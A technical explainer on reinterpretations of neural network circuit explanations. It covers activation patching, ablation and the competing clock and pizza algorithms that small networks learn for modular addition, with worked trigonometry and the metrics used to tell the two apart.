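# Reinterpretations of well-known neural network circuit explanations

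## What a circuit explanation claims and how it can be revised

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are correct. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody chooses the method the trained network uses to turn an input into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method by reverse-engineering the network.

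A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe is responsible for a given behaviour. A circuit explanation is a claim about which components matter, what each does, and what algorithm they carry out together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme for image-recognition networks and traced, for instance, how a dog-head detector draws on neurons for eyes, snouts and fur. Other researchers applied the idea to language models and to small networks trained on arithmetic.

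Several of the best-known circuit explanations have changed since publication. They concern networks that add numbers on a clock face (modular addition), networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group, the circuit in the early language model GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence, and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text. Some of the changes undermine the original explanation much more than others, and understanding why requires knowing what the original explanations claimed.

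### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, usually along with a constant. This sum is its pre-activation. In most of the networks discussed here, the neuron then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Without the bend at zero, stacking layers of neurons would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

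The network first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or symbols, and looks up a learned list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. A transformer, the design behind current language models, then processes these lists with two kinds of components. Attention heads copy information from some token positions to others, and blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately.

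Heads and MLPs both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state after any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Circuit research relies heavily on this because a researcher can remove or swap one component's contribution and leave the other terms in the sum alone, though later components will react to the change. The network converts the final state into logits, one score for each possible output, and then into probabilities.

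### Where, what role, which algorithm

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a made-up circuit as a teaching example. In it, a language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters for this completion.

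This explanation combines three claims. The first is about where the computation happens, which is in this head, this neuron and the connections between them. The second is about what each part does, with the head copying the previous word and the neuron detecting a combination. The last is about the algorithm, which amounts to checking that both words are present and then producing the third word.

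Researchers divide up a circuit explanation in slightly different ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) combines roles and algorithm into a single "what" and distinguishes it from the "where". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a component's causal relevance from its causal role, and both from how the roles depend on one another, which is close to the division used here.

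Evidence for one of these claims doesn't settle the others. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each of these, they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, and the average was 535.8. So in that network, choosing one circuit would still have left hundreds of candidate accounts of what it was doing.

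### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. In the Nobel example, a researcher would run the model on "Nobel Peace", set the second-layer neuron's output to zero, and see the logit for "Prize" drop. The researcher could instead use the neuron's mean output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most components and the rest of the model may never normally receive it.

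Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", it represents that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that a place name should follow. Ablating a component makes the answer worse if the component handles any of these.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another to measure the component's causal effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal outputs, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the MLP's output at one layer with the saved one. The researcher then checks whether the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so a shift suggests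 that the component processes the landmark's identity. If the saved outputs came from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the same experiment would identify components that track the language.

A real model behaves much like this. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) copied the layer 20 internal state at the word "Tower" from a run about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it at the same layer in a run about the Colosseum. The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

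The direction of the swap affects which components an experiment finds. Copying from a working run into a broken one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a broken run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. In the Nobel circuit, with random words as the broken input, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output alone has no effect because the neuron also needs "Peace". A researcher who ran only this experiment would leave the head out of the circuit. The reverse experiment finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings.

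To test a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. This mainly provides evidence about where the computation happens. Evidence about what each component does is harder to get because, as Hu and colleagues explain, the same intervention effect can fit different accounts of a component's role. Other components may also compensate for an ablated one, making it look less important than it was. Hu and colleagues advise writing down the operation that a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions specific to that operation, including which quantities should not change.

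Olah and colleagues went beyond prediction by using their explanation of neurons that respond to curves to set the weights by hand. The handmade neurons closely mimicked the originals. This is about the strongest evidence one can get for a neuron's role, although the originals may sometimes respond to something else as well.

### One computation, two descriptions

Some disagreements about circuits are not disagreements about the facts. Take two neurons that receive the same number x with opposite signs, so that one outputs ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). A later component adds the two outputs. If x is 3 the sum is 3 + 0, and if x is −3 it is 0 + 3. In general

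ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

One researcher might report a pair of one-sided detectors, one for positive inputs and one for negative, while another might report that the network computes an absolute value. Both are right, and no experiment on the pair could favour either description. For example, ablating the second neuron reduces the output for x = −3 from 3 to 0, as both researchers would predict if they knew how the pair computes the absolute value. A third researcher who said that the pair squares its input would be making a different claim, and a false one, because the output for x = 3 is 3, not 9.

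The identity also works in the other direction. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) splits a single ReLU into a straight line and an absolute value, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. When the straight-line parts cancel across many neurons, only the absolute values remain. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that modular addition networks keep perfect accuracy when their activation function is replaced with the absolute value after training.

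Two descriptions may also agree only over a certain range of inputs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) includes a two-neuron implementation of XOR, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), where x and y are each 0 or 1. By the identity above, this equals |x − y|, the distance between the inputs. "It computes XOR" and "it computes a distance" are both true when the inputs are limited to 0 and 1. If the inputs are 5 and 2, the output is 3, which is the distance between them but not a truth value.

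### Groups and cosets

Explaining the arithmetic networks requires a little algebra. The integers modulo 6 are the numbers 0 to 5 with addition that wraps around, so that 4 + 5 = 3. They form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. In a group, the bracketing makes no difference, one member (here 0) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it (4 undoes 2, since 2 + 4 = 0).

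A subgroup is a smaller set inside the group that is itself a group. The set {0, 3} is a subgroup because 3 + 3 = 0, so adding its members always gives 0 or 3. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. Adding 1 to both members of {0, 3} gives {1, 4}, adding 2 gives {2, 5}, and adding 3 gives {0, 3} again. Each of the six numbers is therefore in exactly one of the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

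A neuron might be active when the input is 1 or 4 and silent otherwise. As in the absolute value case, "active on 1 and 4" and "active on a coset of {0, 3}" describe the same neuron, but the second description connects it to addition. Any member of {1, 4} plus any member of {2, 5} lands in {0, 3}. A network that tracked only these cosets could narrow every sum down to two candidates. If it also tracked the cosets of {0, 2, 4}, which are the even and the odd numbers, it could determine which candidate was right.

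In other groups, the order in which elements are combined matters. One example is the group of six rearrangements of three objects, where shifting a subgroup from the left can give a different set than shifting it from the right.

### From one network to the next

Researchers study toy networks in the hope that what they find will hold in other networks. This idea is called the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar circuits. Olah and colleagues stated it in 2020 after seeing the same curve detectors in several image-recognition networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but they said their evidence was anecdotal.

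Researchers disagree about how much interpretability depends on universality. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, hold that without it the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed, since each network might solve the same task in its own way. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would survive but would have to concentrate on a handful of important models. Their view seems better, because an accurate account of one widely used model is worth having even if it applies to no other.

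The survey by Barez and colleagues also distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks converge on the same algorithms and recurring patterns of computation, from a strong version, that their internal representations converge too. They find reasonable support for the weak version and fragile support for the strong one. *What, Where, and How* (2026) draws a different distinction, based on a comparison of two language models on program code. The same concepts had circuitry in both models, but the circuitry was in different places and built up differently over the layers. With only two models, this evidence is suggestive at most.

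### Five kinds of revision

Later work can change a circuit explanation in at least five ways, and each leaves a different part of the original standing.

- Researchers find a different algorithm in other networks trained on the same task. Every claim about the original network stands, and only the expectation that other networks would match it suffers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, did this for modular addition, although *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that the two algorithms are really so different.
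- Researchers propose a rival explanation of the same networks, as happened with group multiplication. The observations stand, and often the list of components too, but the algorithm is in doubt, and usually the roles with it, unless the rivals turn out to be two descriptions of one computation.
- Researchers complete a step that the original left unexplained, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* does for the neurons in modular addition networks. All three of the original claims stand, and the algorithm gains a part that was missing.
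- Researchers give a new description of a component's function, as they did for certain attention heads in the GPT-2 small circuit. The component keeps its place in the circuit and the broad algorithm may survive, but the old account of that component's role goes.
- Researchers show that the explanation holds for a narrower range of inputs, or that a component plays a narrower range of roles, than readers had assumed. The explanation stands where its authors tested it, which is all that patching could support in the first place, since, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching results say nothing about prompts unlike those in the experiment.

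## Two algorithms for modular addition: the clock and the pizza

Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. A network trained on modular addition receives each number as an arbitrary token, with no information about its position on a clock. Before training, 8 is no closer to 7 than to 3, and the network must learn from examples how to combine two tokens.

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, first described how a small transformer performs modular addition, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave the full account. Their main network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and it adds modulo 113. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and the prediction comes from the last position. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769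 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right while failing on the rest, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the circuit to explain this delayed jump, which researchers call grokking, but the circuit explanation is the part that later researchers have debated.

### The clock

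The explanation starts with the embeddings. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p.

Here p is the modulus and k is the frequency, which sets how far each step moves around the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30° and the numbers are arranged as on a clock face, but anticlockwise, as angles are in mathematics. With k = 5, each step is 150°, so the numbers fall on the same twelve points in a different order.

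Adding two numbers now amounts to adding their angles. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, but two identities from school trigonometry get from one to the other by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to a + b. Wrapping around needs no extra work, because an angle past 360° is back at the start. The network then compares this point with the point for each possible answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products (a dot product):

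cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's logit for c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

For example, to add 8 and 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, the number 8 is placed at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities then give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which represents 2. The logit is 1 for 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side of the circle from 2.

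With a large modulus, a single circle gives the correct answer a logit only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer's. At p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two logits separates it clearly from the correct one. Nanda and colleagues' main network adds up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their cosines all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

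Multiplication is the awkward step because neurons add up weighted inputs and don't naturally multiply them. An attention head can multiply, because its output is the product of how strongly it attends to a position and what it copies from there. If both depend on the inputs, the output contains terms like cos(wa)cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues found two of the four heads doing this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads share a frequency and their variations cancel, so together they only make the embeddings larger.

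On this account, the ReLU neurons must produce the remaining products, at 14, 41 and 42. Nanda and colleagues showed that formulas containing such products fit the neurons well, but they didn't derive how a layer of ReLUs produces them. Some details of the model remained unclear, according to a later comment under the original post.

### The evidence for the clock

A Fourier transform rewrites any pattern as a sum of sinusoids. An arbitrary lookup table for 113 numbers would spread over all 56 available frequencies, but the network's embeddings concentrated on six, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Attention patterns, neuron activations and logits were also periodic. This shows that the network works with circles, but not what computation it performs on them.

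The weights from the neurons to the logits are more informative. They consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies, ten directions in all, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the total size. If the explanation is right, the neurons' combined activity along each direction should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). That single term explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each direction. A weighted sum of the five clock logits explained 95% of the variance in the network's actual logits across every combination of a, b and c. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in sinusoids of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

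Nanda and colleagues then ran ablations and measured the loss, the error score that training reduces. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons' outputs with the fitted polynomials raised it by 3%, and keeping only the parts of the neurons' activity that the trigonometric identities require lowered it by 77%. Removing the ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

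The improvements are smaller than the percentages make them seem, because the loss was already around 0.0000002 and the network already answered almost everything correctly. Still, an explanation that works slightly better than the network probably leaves out little that matters for the task.

Nanda and colleagues also trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed between runs. They then varied the number of layers, the share of pairs used for training and the modulus, and concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and generalised correctly used some version of the algorithm. The fit varied, and in one run trained on 80% of the pairs, the clock formula explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits. Still, a reader in early 2023 could reasonably have concluded that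 this is how transformers learn to add.

### Adding without multiplying

Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary learned attention, much like Nanda and colleagues' network. Model A has constant attention, so every head attends to both numbers with the same fixed strength, whatever the numbers are. Each head can therefore only pass on a fixed combination of the two embeddings, and the neurons in effect receive the embeddings' sum.

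Both models reached perfect accuracy, and both placed the numbers on circles. Model A, however, does something other than the clock with them. It starts from the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. Two more identities, for the sum of two cosines and the sum of two sines, show where:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The bracket on the right is a point at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front shortens the vector according to how far apart a and b are, and when it is negative it flips the vector to the opposite side. The next step doubles the angle, which turns half the sum into the whole sum:

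|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).

According to *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Zhong and colleagues established this doubling by listing the layer's outputs for all inputs, rather than by working out how the neurons achieve it. The final step is the same dot product as before, and it gives the pizza's logit for c:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43). This point is 0.87 from the centre, at 210°, halfway between the two inputs. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, the position of 2. Each logit is 0.87 times the clock's, so the logit is 0.87 for 2, 0.75 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −0.87 for 8.

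The pair 11 + 3 also makes 2, and the average of its two points lies at 30°, directly across the centre from the average for 8 + 6. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, and the region closest to that line forms two opposite slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, since twice 30° and twice 210° are the same direction.

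For a single circle, the extra factor doesn't change which answer has the highest logit, as long as the factor isn't zero. It only changes how far that logit is above the others. In the clock, this margin is the same for every pair, while in the pizza it is large when a and b are close together on the circle and small when they are far apart.

### Opposite points

On a twelve-hour face, 1 and 7 sit opposite each other. Their average is the centre of the circle, and the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is |cos(90°)| = 0, so the pizza algorithm gives all twelve answers a logit of zero. The pair (2, 8) has the same average, but its answer is 10 rather than 8, so no further computation on the average could recover both answers. The clock algorithm still works for 1 and 7 because it adds their angles, 30° and 210°, to get 240°, which gives 8 a logit of 1.

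With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close, and noise can easily outweigh a very small logit. More frequencies help because each arranges the numbers differently, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. Model A's main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, such as 30 and 4, the factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third. If the three circles are weighted equally, the correct answer, 34, gets a total of 0.90 and the next-highest answer gets 0.82. With only the first circle, the two would be nearly tied.

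Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in Model A's embeddings. With one circle, accuracy was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, although a footnote in the paper gives 99.7% for the three main circles. Model B's accuracy with three circles was 100%.

Model A also has a more specific fix for opposite pairs. Each of its main circles has a companion at double the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. On the companion to the twelve-hour face, 1 and 7 both sit at 60°. Reversing that direction gives 240°, the position of 8 on the original face and the answer that the main circle misses. The companion contributes −cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c)), where w belongs to the main circle, and this contribution is strongest for opposite pairs. For nearby pairs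 it counts against the correct answer, so the companion must carry less weight than the main circle.

In the fully trained network, these companions contribute little. Alone, they give 16.7% accuracy, and removing them lowers the network's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect the companions are left over from an earlier stage of training. In a snapshot of another constant-attention network after 600 passes through the data, removing one companion cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, which fits this explanation.

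Adding more ordinary circles would not have let the pizza algorithm solve (1, 7) modulo 12. Every odd frequency puts the two numbers opposite each other again, and every even frequency gives the answers 8 and 2 the same logit. This is one reason to be careful with the clock-face example, which is easy to follow but uses a modulus that is harder for the pizza algorithm than the prime moduli that both groups used.

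### Measuring the difference

The most direct evidence that Model A uses the pizza algorithm comes from fitting both formulas to its logits while keeping only one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99.18%, 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance on the three circles, while the clock formula explained between 75.38% and 75.62%.

The clock and pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which averages 2/π, or about 0.64. A calculation shows that the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a model that implemented the pizza algorithm perfectly, so the 75% doesn't imply that Model A is three-quarters clock.

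Zhong and colleagues defined two metrics to sort large numbers of networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, measures whether a network treats its two inputs interchangeably. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding lists how much the logit changes when each coordinate of the embedding changes slightly. For a triple (a, b, c), one computes the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the embeddings of a and b, then takes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gradient symmetricity is the average of this similarity over a sample of triples, 100 in these experiments.

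A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings has identical gradients for both inputs, so its gradient similarity is 100%. In a clock, each gradient depends on the other input. The clock formula puts the two gradients at angles w(c−b) and w(c−a), so their similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's score is fairly uninformative because the model's design practically forces it. Model B's score is clearly too low for a pizza, but it is also above the zero expected of an ideal clock.

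Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. For each difference d, one collects the correct logits of all pairs with a − b = d and computes their standard deviation. The metric is the average of these over all d, divided by the standard deviation of the correct logits over all pairs:

distance irrelevance = (average spread at a fixed difference) / (spread over all pairs).

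The ratio is zero if the difference fully determines the logit, as in the pizza, and close to 1 if the difference has no influence. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Model A's design determines its gradient symmetricity but not this ratio, because neurons that received only the sum could in principle have corrected for its length.

The metric is undefined for a perfect clock, because its correct logits are all equal and both spreads in the ratio are zero. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes the pattern of its imperfections, which depend on a + b. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these imperfections arise because the final comparison with the candidate answers is slightly inaccurate.

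The dividing line is also partly a matter of convention. In the published paper, Zhong and colleagues put typical pizzas below 0.4 and typical clocks above it, but an earlier version used 0.5. When the metrics disagree, they take low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for the pizza and high gradient symmetricity as ruling out the clock.

### Between the two models

Models A and B are the ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α between 0 and 1 and replaced each head's attention pattern M with

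αM + (1−α)J,

where J is the constant pattern. At α = 0 this is Model A, and at α = 1 it is Model B. They trained many one-layer networks of width 128 (the length of the lists of numbers passed between components) with α chosen at random, and then many more with widths between 32 and 512.

Among networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates learned the clock, with a clear transition in between. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the clock, and the boundary was almost a straight line when plotted against rate and width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the layers that process whole vectors, while a head's attention to a position remains a single number at any width. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with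 certain circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

Ordinary attention therefore makes the clock likely at these sizes but does not guarantee it. At width 1024 and full attention, Zhong and colleagues found a pizza after several tries, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They also followed one network with full attention through training, and a pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded. The transition persisted under changes to the set-up, including a different activation function, separate embeddings for the two inputs, and the equals sign that Nanda and colleagues had used.

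The analysis above covers only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority of those trained. "The Clock and the Pizza" counted a network as circular only if the four main directions of variation in its embeddings were almost pure sinusoids, with an average score of at least 99.5%. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34.31% met this standard, compared with 9.95% of two-layer networks, 11.55% of three-layer networks and 6.08% of four-layer networks. Some of the remaining networks arranged the numbers roughly along a line, and some along looping curves in three dimensions.

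The paper left the question of how these non-circular networks add for future work. Some of them may work much like a clock or a pizza, because the threshold is strict and a direction that mixed two frequencies would fail it. But the paper doesn't show that there are exactly two ways to learn modular addition.

Small design choices outside attention also affected what the networks learned. In networks with no attention and one layer of neurons, concatenating the two embeddings instead of adding them produced mostly non-circular solutions with very high distance irrelevance. When circles did form, the logits were similar to the clock algorithm's but did not quite match them.

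### What became of the clock

These findings did not refute the clock in the networks where Nanda and colleagues had found it, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledged. They used Model B as their example of a clock. Measurements in the earlier paper support their view. If a network used only the pizza algorithm, the clock formula would explain at most about 80% of the variance in its logits, however many circles the network used. The formula explained 95% in Nanda and colleagues' main network.

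Much of the other evidence for the clock looks weaker in hindsight because a pizza would also produce it, and a researcher relying on that evidence alone could have mistaken Model A for a clock. Both algorithms produce circular embeddings, a handful of key frequencies, and an improvement under ablation. The ablation keeps only the parts of the logits that depend on a + b and c. In a pizza, this replaces the varying factor with its average, which gives the logits the same form as a clock's and removes the pizza's weakness on opposite pairs.

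The pizza did end the assumption that the task determines the algorithm. Models A and B represented the inputs on similar circles and learned the same sums to the same accuracy, but they combined the inputs differently. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) accordingly describes the result as a refinement of Nanda and colleagues' conclusion. But *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, recounts that it became an influential counterexample to the universality hypothesis. *On the geometry and topology of representations* rejects that reading, arguing that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm.

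## Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza both follow one general strategy, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by an overlapping group of researchers, goes further and argues that networks with learned attention and networks with constant attention compute in nearly the same way, so the clock hardly occurs in practice. A network could follow the shared strategy and still contain a clock, so the two claims need separate evidence.

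### Adding by remainders

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us split a sum with a composite modulus into sums with smaller moduli. For example, to find 8 + 11 modulo 15, we can use 15 = 3 × 5. Both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. They leave 3 and 1 when divided by 5, and 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer must also be 4, 9 or 14. Only 4 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number as long as the smaller moduli have no common factor.

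Modulo 15, the numbers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 form a coset, and so do 4, 9 and 14. A cosine of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value throughout the first coset. A cosine of frequency 3 repeats every five numbers, so it has the same value throughout the second. A network with neurons at these two frequencies could raise the logits of every number in each coset, and only 4 would get both increases.

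McCracken and colleagues expected networks with composite moduli to work like this. But they found that a network often learned a single frequency that fitted the factors of the modulus, alongside others that didn't, and that the neurons behaved much the same either way. Zhong and colleagues' modulus, 59, is also prime, so the theorem can't split it up. If networks use something like the theorem there, it must be a looser version.

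### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

The looser version starts from what McCracken and colleagues call a simple neuron. Its pre-activation is one sinusoid in a plus one sinusoid in b, both at the same frequency k:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where w = 2πk/n.

Here n is the modulus, and the phases φ and ψ set where each wave peaks. Each term depends on only one input, so the expression is first-degree. The clock's cos(w(a+b)) is second-degree because it expands into products of a term in a and a term in b.

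Nanda and colleagues had fitted second-degree formulas to their neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. A neuron can be a first-degree sum before the ReLU and still fit such a formula afterward, because setting the sum's negative values to zero creates second-degree terms.

To test the model, McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks per setting. They then replaced the neurons with fitted sinusoids, and over much of the grid the networks still got every answer right. First-degree sinusoids were enough in every layer of the MLPs but only in the first layer of the transformers, whose later layers also needed terms in cos(w(a+b)).

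Simple neurons are common in reasonably wide networks, but the task does not require every neuron to be simple. In narrow layers, many neurons carry a weaker second frequency, which fades as the layer gets wider. In about a quarter of one large set of runs, some neurons mixed several multiples of a frequency, though deleting such neurons from one network barely changed its accuracy. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

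McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as any unbroken run of neighbouring numbers on a circle. For example, Model A, Zhong and colleagues' network with constant attention, has a circle with frequency 44, which for a cosine is the same as 15 because 44 = 59 − 15. Since 4 × 15 = 60, adding 4 to a number moves it once around this circle and 1/59 of a turn further. The neighbours of 0 are therefore 4 and 55, followed by 8 and 51. A cosine that peaks at 0 has the value 0.99 at 4 and 0.98 at 8, so a neuron at this frequency responds almost equally to these numbers, rather than exactly equally as it would for a true coset.

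Their theorem that simple neurons activate only on approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because any sinusoid satisfies it, as they acknowledge in the proof. An approximate coset can be a run of any length, and the cosine above is positive on 29 of the 59 numbers, about half the group. The empirical finding is that sinusoids fit the neurons, and "approximate coset" redescribes that finding.

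The results on composite moduli are also mixed. With modulus 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence for their account. With modulus 91 (7 × 13), they trained MLPs from 100,000 random starting points and found no such preference, and they say this result led them to the idea of approximate cosets. Their account fits both outcomes, so it doesn't predict much about which frequencies a network will choose.

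McCracken and colleagues also say they solved Zhong and colleagues' puzzle about non-circular embeddings. In an MLP trained modulo 91, they plotted pairs of the main directions of variation in the embeddings. Two directions with the same frequency gave a circle, and two with different frequencies gave a looping curve. This explains how such curves can arise, but probably not why most of the 2023 networks failed the test for circularity. That test scored each direction separately, so a network with pure sinusoids would have passed regardless of how the directions were paired.

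### Why a few frequencies are enough

When a network adds up cosines from m frequencies, the correct answer scores m, because every wave peaks there. A wrong answer that is off by d scores

cos(2πk₁d/n) + … + cos(2πkₘd/n).

A wrong answer scores close to m, the number of frequencies, only if it is near the top of every wave at once. Suppose a randomly chosen frequency puts a given wrong answer near the top a quarter of the time. The probability that this happens on all m frequencies is 1/4ᵐ, so with modulus n, about n/4ᵐ wrong answers still score close to m. Each extra frequency cuts that number to a quarter, so the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, or O(log n).

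McCracken and colleagues give a more exact condition. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 1/2 and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. The bound is 4.7 for n = 113, where Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies, and 4.1 for n = 59, where Model A relied mostly on three. The agreement is decent, but the derivation is a heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which McCracken and colleagues admit is quite a bad approximation away from the peak, and it assumes that all frequencies are random and count equally. The frequencies in their own MLPs were not independent, since a network that had learned frequency 2 was less likely to learn 1 or 4.

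The logarithmic growth itself has better support. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and in MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. The exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which learns all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies for modulus n. Adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces the number, and they say they don't know why.

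None of this distinguishes the clock from the pizza, because both algorithms add cosines from several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues compare their strategy to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring connected points that programmers can write with different data structures. They say very different clock and pizza circuits can likewise carry out the same strategy. If they are right, the two algorithms share a strategy but may still differ in how they carry it out.

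### The disc and the torus

*On the geometry and topology of representations* studies how networks execute the computation by examining all the neurons that share a frequency as a cluster, rather than single neurons. The geometry of a cluster depends on its neurons' phases.

Suppose that every neuron in a cluster has equal phases for a and b, so φ = ψ. The trigonometric identities then turn its pre-activation into

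(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

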